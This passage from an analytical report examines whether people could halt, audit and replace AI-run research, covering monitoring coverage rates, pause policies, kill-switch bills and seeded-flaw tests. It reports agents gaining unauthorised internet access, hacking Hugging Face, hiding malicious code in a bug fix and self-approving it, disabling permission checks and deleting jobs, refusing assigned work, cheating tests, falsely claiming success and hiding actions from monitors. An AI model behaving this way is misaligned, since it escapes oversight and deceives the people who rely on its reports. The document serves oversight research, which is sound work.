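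These results suggest that expert direction still matters a lot. The comparison is imperfect, because the undirected agent ran only once and chose its own subject, and the detailed condition added sources as well as advice. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 after brief direction and 84.4 after detailed direction, a much smaller gain. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

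The study also measured only whether people improved an agent's work, though co-improvement promises that the people will get better too. Li and colleagues trained their agents to collaborate with simulated humans, which gives real people no practice. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an experiment that comes a little closer to testing whether people improve. Unrestricted access to an AI model made students worse at working alone later. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers removed this harm, but its students did no better afterwards than students with no AI. Careful design may therefore stop people from losing skills, which would be enough for a fallback, but the experiment gives no sign that they gain any.

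Writing a detailed specification exercises judgement about what is worth measuring, but not the ability to restart a broken training run. Co-improvement would therefore probably do more for a company's future auditors than for its slow programme.

In *Import AI 437*, Jack Clark of Anthropic doubts that it will happen at all (Clark, 2025). He wondered whether Weston and Foerster, the Meta researchers, were "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", though he answered only "Perhaps". They disagree about whether people speed the research up or hold it back. Meta's benchmark results support Weston and Foerster for now. Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend most of their time waiting for a person supports Clark. So does the time that has passed since December 2025, when Weston and Foerster could still say that people did most AI research.

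### Seventy-two hours without agents

One proposed test of a human fallback is whether an institution could run without AI for 72 hours, under stress, starting this week. It was meant mainly for chemical plants, where operators may be allowed to switch to manual control but have never practised doing so.

In one respect a laboratory has it easier. Operators cannot walk away from a distillation column for three days, but researchers can usually save a training run and pause it. A laboratory could therefore pass a lax version of the test by doing nothing until Thursday. A useful version would make people work. Managers might switch off every research agent on a Monday morning, without warning, and set three tasks:

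- The staff on duty confirm, from a list the agents cannot edit, that every agent and every run has stopped, including any that other agents started.
- People who took no part in a recent result trace it back to its code and data, and decide whether they believe it.
- A small team launches a modest training run by hand, keeps it going when machines fail and finds a bug that a colleague has planted.

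A run like OPT-175B's would need a manual restart about every 41 hours at the rate Zhang and colleagues recorded, so the team could expect one or two before the test ended. Some team members might be out of practice at coding. One Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June account had not written any code for about five months.

A three-day drill would test halting thoroughly and auditing reasonably well. It would show little about the slow programme except whether people could start it, since OPT-175B took two months to train. To learn whether people could still take a project from an idea to a finished model, a company would need a drill lasting months, or a team that always worked without AI.

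### Where auditors come from

The narrow view assumes that a company can keep a few abilities and let the rest go. Gusev and Bernal Neira support much of this view but also give the main reason to doubt it. Experienced researchers have rarely taught judgement directly. Juniors picked it up by working beside them on smaller tasks for years, and agents now do those tasks. The two know of no tested way to produce an experienced researcher's understanding without those years of work. The sceptics also warn that existing staff could lose their skills. On this view, a company that gives up human research will eventually lose its auditors too, even if it tries to keep them.

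The best reply is that auditors need to have done research, but not at the agents' speed or volume. A company could keep one small group that carries out whole projects without agents, and rotate its auditors and new recruits through it. Judging by OPT-175B, about twenty people might be enough to take a model from start to finish. The group's models would have little commercial value, and its main purpose would be to train people to judge the work of both humans and agents. Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to deliberately fund the training of junior researchers, because a manager who compares the cost of a junior researcher with the cost of computing power will choose the computing power.

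The company would also have some time to set this up. Most of its senior researchers learned the job before 2025, when people still wrote nearly all the code, so the shortage would appear first among those who joined later. The objection barely applies to halting, which never required research judgement.

Judgement learned on small, hand-made projects may not carry over to the agents' work. Someone who has trained a model using 2022 methods may not recognise a flaw in a method that agents invented last month. The group could get closer to current work by rebuilding the agents' recent results by hand at a smaller scale, which would also serve as an audit. That would get harder as the agents' methods moved further from anything people had designed, and some results may not show up at a small scale at all.

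## Can people stop AI-run research in time?

Halting AI-run research is the least demanding of the four jobs, but it has to happen soon enough to matter. People have to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to decide, have the authority to act, use a mechanism that works, and confirm that the work has stopped. A delay at any of these five steps delays the halt.

### What each step depends on

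Noticing a problem depends on AI more than any other step does, because people mostly see what AI monitors pass on. In August, OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of its stronger models, and for any use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitors need about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they watch.

Before people can stop AI-run research, they have to notice a problem, which could take weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first activity behind the Hugging Face attack to May and the start of the main attack to 8 July, more than five weeks later. During this period, OpenAI often ran several fast evaluations at once, and employees struggled to keep up with the data, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

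The monitors also have weaknesses. They rely partly on the agents' chain of thought, and OpenAI officials accept that a model may plan to break a rule without revealing it there. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

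Once a monitor raises an alert, people have to understand it, often with help from AI. At Anthropic, AI filters and summarises the cases before reviewers read them. OpenAI's August rules reduce how much its staff need to understand. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitors should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

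This rule is sensible because uncertainty leads to a stop instead of a longer investigation, but it can only work if alerts are fairly rare. If Anthropic's staff spent half an hour on each of the 100,000 or so transcripts that its monitors flag every week, they would need 1,250 people working full time.

The authority to stop a run is the step that depends least on AI, since people still make the big decisions. OpenAI's rule lets the teams on duty stop a run without waiting for the chief executive. An agent that could approve or extend its own runs would weaken this step, but companies do not appear to have given agents that power.

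A stop can be manual or automatic. Anthropic has built a system that ends a task and alerts a person as soon as an agent appears to be trying to escape its test environment, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's rule instead gives people half an hour to investigate first. Stopping first is safer when minutes matter, and ending a single task by mistake does little harm. Interrupting a large training run by mistake would do much more, which may be why OpenAI wants people to look first. An automatic stop that depends on an AI monitor's signal will not work if the monitor misses the problem.

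Confirming that agents have stopped is hard because they can start other jobs. Pistillo and colleagues quote an assessment that internal agents plausibly have the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", which are agents running without the company's permission. An independent list of jobs is therefore enough only if staff can compare it with what the chips are doing. If a company is withdrawing all its AI, it should probably switch off the AI monitors last, so they can help find any agents it has missed.

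### Two and a half hours on 20 September

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not trigger, so staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit.

Noticing the problem and getting a person to look at it took at most 18 minutes, and everything after that took about 147 minutes. AI noticed the problem well within the 30 minutes that OpenAI had set in August. The longer delay came from the steps that people were responsible for once the automatic stop had failed. It is unclear how they divided that time among working out what had happened, finding someone to decide, and carrying out the stop.

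Under OpenAI's August rule, teams should pause a run within half an hour of an alert unless they have established that it is a false alarm. Nolan describes OpenAI's new tools as pausing the run automatically if nobody resolves the alert in time, but in its August post OpenAI says only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". In the September incident, the alert was real and the run continued for two hours past the half-hour limit, which an automatic pause would have prevented.

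The incident is also a small test of the human fallback, because people had to do a job that a machine normally does. They succeeded, but slowly, though the delay may have done little harm this time because OpenAI said it contained the incident. At the average rate of the agents in the Navier–Stokes run, a single agent would write about 370,000 tokens in two and a half hours, which would take a person roughly 18 hours to read. Pistillo and colleagues quote a speech that Altman gave to the United Nations Security Council that same week, in which he said AI could move so fast that people can no longer "intervene when needed".

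The incident shows that staff can be slow to stop an agent even when they have a fast alert and a written deadline. One incident cannot establish how quickly OpenAI usually responds, however. The staff may have been slow because the activity looked harmless, and they might have acted within minutes if an agent had been attacking a hospital.

### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as inference with tools, which is how the agents do their everyday work. It announced the wider pause on Friday 25 September and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to an Associated Press report in Business Day. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

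The wording did not cover less capable models or the use of the top models without tools. OpenAI later described what it resumed as "internal inference", which suggests that customers kept their access throughout.

Some research is known to have continued, and AI agents did part of it. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the work also helped other companies. It is unclear whether the agents ran on the paused models, as an exception to OpenAI's own pause, or on older ones, as a partial fallback like the one proposed in the case for older models. Either way, OpenAI's researchers did not have to work without AI.

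OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems. The 11 days in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* start on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. The wider pause came later, and lasted only six days if it began on the day OpenAI announced it.

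Training resumed about three weeks before this was announced on 23 October. During those weeks, people outside the company had no obvious way to tell whether its most capable models were still idle.

### The pauses of the summer

OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work earlier in the summer. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out three powers for governments that are also useful for comparing these pauses: restricting training, post-training and inference. If a company stops only training, its existing agents can continue doing research.

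| | OpenAI, announced in August | Anthropic, announced around the end of August | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Two incidents reported in late July, one during a test by the UK AI Security Institute | An agent's unauthorised internet access |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models, and the largest planned training run | Some training of unreleased models | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models |
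| What is known to have continued | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Security work | Security testing by AI agents |
| Length | Two weeks, with no end date for the largest run when OpenAI announced it | Several weeks | 6 to 11 days |

The September pause was the shortest but probably the broadest, because it also covered agents that were already in use. OpenAI's main step in August was to stop a form of post-training. On 7 August it had also paused any Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements, but its staff could still use agents for other work. The technology site tbreak, citing the BBC, reported that smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead while the largest run waited.

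OpenAI did not answer Reuters' questions about when its two-week slowdown began, so it is hard to measure how long it took to respond to the July attack. Anthropic's pause was even less visible. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might justify a pause like OpenAI's. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. If that pause began soon after the late-July incidents, it was probably under way or only just over when Axios published.

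Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad-hoc decisions. Both pauses support his point about verification, because each company chose when to disclose its pause and outsiders had to rely on its account of what had stopped.

Still, the pauses are good evidence that people at both companies have the authority to stop expensive work and will use it, which one could reasonably have doubted before July. They are weak evidence that people could stop it within minutes, because managers ordered each pause after the incident that prompted it, when they had time to discuss what to include. They are no evidence of whether people could carry on without AI afterwards, since neither company is known to have asked its researchers to try, and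 Axios reported in August that neither was stopping.

### What officials could order

The US government has already ordered one company to restrict access to its AI models. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which describes the use of export-control law as plausible but the facts as murky. Anthropic announced within seven hours that it was disabling access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government lifted the order after several weeks, according to the think tank CEPA.

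The order shows that a government and a company can turn off access to a model within an evening. But officials chose when to act, and the letter was about who could use two finished models, not about research in progress.

Two bills would give officials clearer powers. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. It would require large developers to keep the ability to cut a model's computing power, disable some of its capabilities, block users or shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take these steps after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including an AI system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, one that hides its actions from monitors, and unintended conduct that causes at least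 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

Officials would have to rely on the company to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. They could check this with audits and site inspections. The bill is therefore strongest on authority and confirmation, the two steps outsiders knew least about during the companies' own pauses. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the maximum fine for defying an emergency order as $20 million a day.

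The bill fits research less well. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only if the company offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. An unreleased model used only inside the company might fall outside those limits, depending on whether officials treat it as part of a product already on sale. Yet this summer's pauses mainly concerned unreleased models.

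The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would apply more directly to research. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Developers would also have to report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews, which would give officials some chance of noticing trouble.

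Neither bill looks suited to stopping research within minutes. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult two other senior officials before issuing an order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason it was "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to deal with a cyber intrusion. He seems right, but an order could still matter over days if a company refuses to stop or wants to restart too soon.

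Thierer also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that a compulsory kill switch would be a point of failure in systems that banks and power grids depend on. This objection is stronger for public services than for research, since a laboratory can usually save its work and wait. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

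Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a floor vote in December. On 18 November, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but called the scope and timing of any laws uncertain under divided government. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

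### Inside and outside the data centre

Even a well-drafted order needs a mechanism to carry it out. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute graded the technology governments would need for a halt. "High" means there is no technical obstacle, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

Barnett and colleagues gave high grades to inspecting data centres and to restricting what happens there, for example by switching off chips or limiting the connections between them. They gave low grades to controls built into the chips and to monitoring through software, which they warn may be easier to subvert than the alternatives. The grades are preliminary and date from July 2025, but they suggest that officials would find it much easier to shut down a whole site than to pick out one dangerous project and leave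 the rest running.

A company has an advantage in stopping AI-run research because it owns or rents the machines and knows, or should know, what it is running on them. It can stop one project without shutting down the whole building. If its software controls fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did, staff can still cut the power, though that would also interrupt everyone else's work.

The company loses this advantage if the agents copy themselves elsewhere, as in Lermen's scenario. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown relatively straightforward inside data centres, but if the system has spread to personal computers, finding the copies may be effectively impossible. They list shutting down parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area as possible last resorts to research further. They say it is unclear whether such a shutdown is technically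 feasible.

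## Can people check research they did not do?

A company that has stopped its agents still has their code, data and results, and its staff have to decide which to trust. They can do this with three kinds of audit. In a result audit, they run the method again to see whether it works. In a process audit, they look for anything the agents hid or skipped. In a judgement audit, they consider whether the experiment was the right one to run and what its outcome means.

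Suppose an agent reports that a new filter for the training text raises a small model's mathematics score by three points. For a result audit, staff would retrain the model with and without the filter. For a process audit, they would read the logs to see how many filters the agent tried and whether any test questions got into the training text. For a judgement audit, they would ask whether mathematics was worth improving and whether a gain in a small model is likely to carry over to a large one.

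### Checking a result

Checking a result is usually much easier than producing it. The agent may have tried a hundred filters, but the staff need to test only the one it recommends. The CORE-Bench benchmark, which Anthropic uses as evidence in *When AI builds itself*, consists of such work, in which a paper's code is rerun on its data to see whether this reproduces the published result.

Rerunning an experiment takes little thought but can take a lot of computing power. Scores vary by chance between training runs. If the typical variation (the standard deviation) is as large as the claimed gain, staff need about 16 runs with the filter and 16 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. That many runs is practical for a small model but impractical for one like OPT-175B, which took two months to train.

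A rerun can also expose a lucky result without anybody reading the agent's logs. Suppose none of the hundred filters has any effect and scores have a standard deviation of one point. The best filter will still score about 2.5 points above average. When staff retest only that filter, most of the gain will disappear.

But rerunning an experiment cannot expose a flaw in its method. If the test questions are in the training text, the model will do just as well the second time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company document of that name, describes a worse case from a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July. An agent running without its normal safeguards hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then approved the change from a second account it controlled. A reviewer who checked only whether the fix worked could have missed the attack.

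### Checking the process

The difficulty of checking a process depends mostly on the records. In a case Anthropic disclosed in August, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and their operators did not notice until a manual review three days later, according to a Benzinga article on Webull. The review did not require anyone to redo the task.

Finding the right record can take much longer than understanding it. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that one of the company's security incidents took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. One incident is fairly easy to understand once someone has found it. Mythos 5 correctly worked out that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real,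 and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's first search missed some relevant transcripts, according to its account of the incidents. The company came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents.

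A human-only team could repeat the first scan, because ordinary software can search text for addresses. It could not use Claude for the second stage. At one minute per transcript, reading all 9.2 million would take about 77 person-years of work, so the team would have to narrow the list with more searches or read a sample.

Sometimes reviewers have no record to check. The blog commentary on the risk report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company was not logging this employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that would confirm this, so more reviewers would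 not have helped.

Records can also become less trustworthy. Anthropic disclosed that text from its models' chain of thought had accidentally leaked into the calculation of training rewards, in at least an estimated 2.7 percent of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write its reasoning for the grader. That reasoning would then be less reliable for an auditor trying to find out what the model did.

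Outside auditors also face a problem of access. Anthropic let METR see sensitive data and interview staff for its November assessment of how fast the company's research is moving, but redacted much of the published version. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Pistillo and colleagues add that most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and that METR's planned check of how much computing power Anthropic spends on safety was dropped midway. Readers can judge METR's reasoning but can't check much of the evidence behind it.

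### Checking a judgement

Checking a judgement is often about as hard as making it. To decide whether the agent should have worked on a mathematics filter, a reviewer has to know what else it could have tried, what resources that would have taken and which of the model's weaknesses matter most. The reviewer can't check the choice by rerunning an experiment. If the choice was bad, the company may find out only after it has trained a large model, or may never find out, because nobody ran the better experiment.

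Reviewers who start from an agent's recommendation may also find it hard to form their own view. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by the Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, examines how agents affect experts' judgement calls in research. The researchers covertly assigned the agents an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

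Pistillo and colleagues do not report what the participants would have chosen without an agent, so it is hard to tell how worrying this is. If the participants had two equally attractive options, about half would have picked the favoured one anyway, and the agents raised that share by 36 percentage points. If the favoured option was usually the more attractive one, the agents mattered less. The participants also did not know that their agents were biased, whereas people auditing the work of agents they have just switched off would presumably be suspicious.

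An agent still influences a judgement audit after it has been switched off, because its write-up determines which options the reviewers see and which one looks natural. A simple precaution would be to give reviewers the original question and the raw data, and have them write down their own choice before they read the agent's. This would take longer than approving a recommendation because the reviewers would have to make the judgement themselves.

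### What fifty readings a week can show

Companies already audit their agents' work, but mostly for misconduct rather than bad science. The best-known figures come from Anthropic, where monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50 of them. The blog commentary and Pistillo and colleagues both trace the 50 to the August risk report. The 100,000 comes from a separate Anthropic publication about the pace of AI development. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the share of transcripts flagged that the company's most-used internal platform generates 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

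AI first filters out apparent false alarms, leaving the 50. AI control researchers, who work on containing models that may be misaligned, then read them, almost always finishing within a week of the agent's activity.

Monitoring was incomplete from February to July, the period that the risk report covers. One monitor read all the extended reasoning from common agent tools, but without the prompts. Another also read prompts, but checked only 25 percent of the consequential actions in common coding tools, 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involved tools, and about 0.02 percent of the rest. According to the blog commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. At that rate, an agent would have to misbehave about 1,500 times for the monitor to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least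 once. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published at the end of August, says the company has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

If reviewers read 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week and find no fault in a given week's sample, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of all transcripts contain a fault. This follows from the chance that n random transcripts are all clean, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a fraction p of all transcripts contains a fault. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

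| Random transcripts read, all clean | Fault rate is below | Faulty transcripts still possible in a week of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one week at the present rate) | 6% | 3 million |
| 2,600 (one year at the present rate) | 0.12% | 60,000 |
| 41,600 (one year with ten full-time reviewers) | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 100,000 (one week, as many as the monitors flag) | 0.003% | 1,500 |

The row for ten reviewers assumes half an hour per transcript. At that speed, the 50 transcripts Anthropic now reviews each week take about 25 hours, less than one full-time job. Reviewing every flag would mean reading 100,000 transcripts a week, which would take 1,250 people.

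Even the 6 percent bound does not apply to Anthropic's 50 transcripts, because it holds only for a random sample and these are the ones that AI found most suspicious. If all 50 turned out to be innocent, we would learn something about the monitors' false alarms but very little about the 998 or 999 in every thousand transcripts that the monitors did not flag. Likewise, if half of the 50 were bad, it would not follow that half of all transcripts are.

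Anthropic still has good reason to read flagged transcripts, because random checks measure common faults well but rarely find rare ones. If one transcript in a week of 50 million contained sabotage, a random sample of 100,000 would have a 0.2 percent chance of including it. Even a mediocre monitor would do much better. Anthropic also needs to read random transcripts to learn how much the monitors miss, and it could start doing so with a handful of people.

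Random checks matter more for a human-only team because it has no AI monitors. Once the agents have stopped, the team also has a fixed set of transcripts and can concentrate on the important ones. If 100,000 transcripts involved training the next model, and the team read 3,000 of them at random and found no faults, then probably no more than about 100 of the 100,000 would be faulty. Ten people could read the 3,000 in about four weeks.

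These numbers hold only if each fault is visible in a single transcript. Anthropic has found that some attacks by outsiders show up only across many requests, and a fault could similarly be spread across several agents that each take one harmless-looking step. The numbers also hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognise only half, every bound in the table doubles, and a year of review at the present rate that found no faults would still be consistent with up to about 120,000 faulty transcripts a week.

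### Testing the reviewers

Very little published evidence shows how many faults reviewers catch. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This gives reviewers a reason to hurry, but that doesn't show they miss more faults. A company could look at its revert rate, the share of accepted code changes that it later undoes.

If agents doubled the number of accepted changes and the revert rate stayed flat, that would be mildly reassuring, because careless reviewing should eventually raise the rate. But the company would still be undoing about twice as many changes, and developers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault in it. A subtle bug that makes a model slightly worse, or a back door that nobody has used yet, would not affect the revert rate.

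Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing where the faults are, so a seeded-flaw test plants them. Pistillo and colleagues give two examples from other fields in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays while they work, and records how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose true results are known only to the regulator, and they face sanctions if they do badly.

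Pistillo and colleagues propose the same for AI companies. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a back door, throughout the agents' activity and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the people. The overall catch rate is the product of the rates at each stage. If monitors flagged 90 percent of the planted flaws, the filter kept 90 percent of those and reviewers recognised 80 percent of what they saw, the company would catch about 65 percent. A human-only team would have no monitors to flag work for its reviewers, so it would need a different test, with flaws planted in unflagged work.

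By the same 3/n rule, reviewers who caught all 50 planted flaws could still be missing up to 6 percent of similar ones. To get that below 1 percent, they would have to catch all of about 300. They probably do worse in real reviews than on the test, since people are more careful when they suspect a test.

Apollo Research has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real records of agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no published tests like these for the human reviewers. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the human review step or of the AI summaries that reviewers rely on. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

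One likely reason is that regulators require the airport and laboratory tests, but nobody requires AI companies to run them. Other likely reasons are that good planted flaws take expert time to make, someone has to make sure that a planted back door never reaches a working system, and a poor score would be embarrassing. Secrecy is a more defensible reason, because a published list of flaws that reviewers missed could teach future models what to try. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving the weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its report. But a company could publish the miss rate without publishing the flaws.

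Seeded flaws work best for results and processes, where the tester knows that the planted item is wrong. For judgements, testers could plant a clearly bad proposal and see whether anyone overrides it, as Pistillo and colleagues also suggest. Testers could not easily use a subtly bad proposal, because experts might disagree about whether it was bad.

### Errors that survive careful review

Reviewers who catch planted flaws may still miss the errors that agents actually make. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this is likely in alignment research, even if no agent attempts sabotage.

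Research tasks can be divided into crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement of them is systematically wrong. Alignment research has many tasks of this kind because researchers cannot safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much the results tell them about the model they are worried about.

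Human researchers face the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' errors would be harder to catch:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they do not.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so tip off the model under test.
- Agents with the same weights and training tend to be wrong in the same way.
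- Agents produce so much evidence that nobody can trace how the pieces depend on one another.
- Later agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

Some evidence suggests that current models mislead people about their work, though it comes from artificial tests. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

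Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goal. Ten papers then each report evidence that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance is 33 percent. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Bowkis and colleagues.) A reviewer who treated the papers as independent could find no mistake in any of them and still approve a dangerous model.

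In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light before finding out they were wrong. An alignment team may not get the chance to correct its errors if the company deploys the model first.

Much alignment work is arguably well defined enough to check, but this argument covers only known failures, and unknown ones are the main worry. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had agents work on ten known kinds of failure, with 28 people who had published on the relevant failure as a human baseline. Benchmarks or automated auditing tools could score the results. The paper warns, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that its findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Its benchmarks are also only substitutes for how a model behaves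 in real use.

A better reply is that the catastrophe happens only if the company acts on the assessment. A human-only team that cannot tell whether the latest model is safe can recommend leaving it switched off. It does not have to find the hidden error, as long as the company treats "we don't know" as a no. Most of the five reasons are for distrusting agents' research, so they apply much less to new experiments that people design and run themselves. A few such experiments would add evidence that does not depend on the agents' weights or training. In the example above, one independent human experiment of the same strength would reduce the risk more than another ten papers that rest on the shared assumption.

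This reply has a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues expect the misleading assessment to look convincing, so the team may not realise that it doesn't know. The company would therefore need a rule that does not depend on how persuasive the evidence looks. For example, it could refuse to deploy a model unless people have independently tested the few claims on which the safety case depends. People could still choose the wrong claims, or share a mistaken assumption with the agents that learned from human writing. Some safety questions may also be too hard for people to test at all, in which case the company would hold the model back indefinitely.

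Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to make such checks more manageable. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies designed to capture its lessons. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its success would show how much the studies had preserved. People could check a few studies far more thoroughly than thousands. However, a company would have to prepare these studies while its agents were still running, and its staff would have to consider whether the agents had left out anything important.

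## How much slower would research be without AI?

A company can audit its existing results to learn which ones to trust, but auditing produces no new results. To plan a slow programme, the company also needs to know how fast its people could work with the agents off. The simplest estimate is that if AI multiplies the pace of research by u, removing it leaves 1/u of the present pace. A company that AI has made twice as fast would fall to half its present pace, and one made twelve times as fast would fall to about 8 percent.

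Both of those numbers are about Anthropic. Its staff say AI makes them about twelve times as productive, while METR estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Much of the disagreement about u comes from confusing the uplift of individuals with the uplift of the whole process. The rule is also wrong to assume that only the AI has changed since people worked without it. Companies have also bought far more chips, rebuilt their working habits around agents and used up some of the easier ideas.

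### Individual uplift and the pace of the company

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the twelvefold figure for staff who use Anthropic's most capable internal model. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

People can be twelve times as productive in a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction f of the research process by a factor s and leaves the rest as it was. The uplift of the whole process is then

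u = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

By Amdahl's law, if AI makes part of the research process 12 times faster, the whole process becomes twice as fast when that part originally took about 55 percent of the time. The other 45 percent, such as waiting for experiments to finish, then takes up about nine tenths of the new total.

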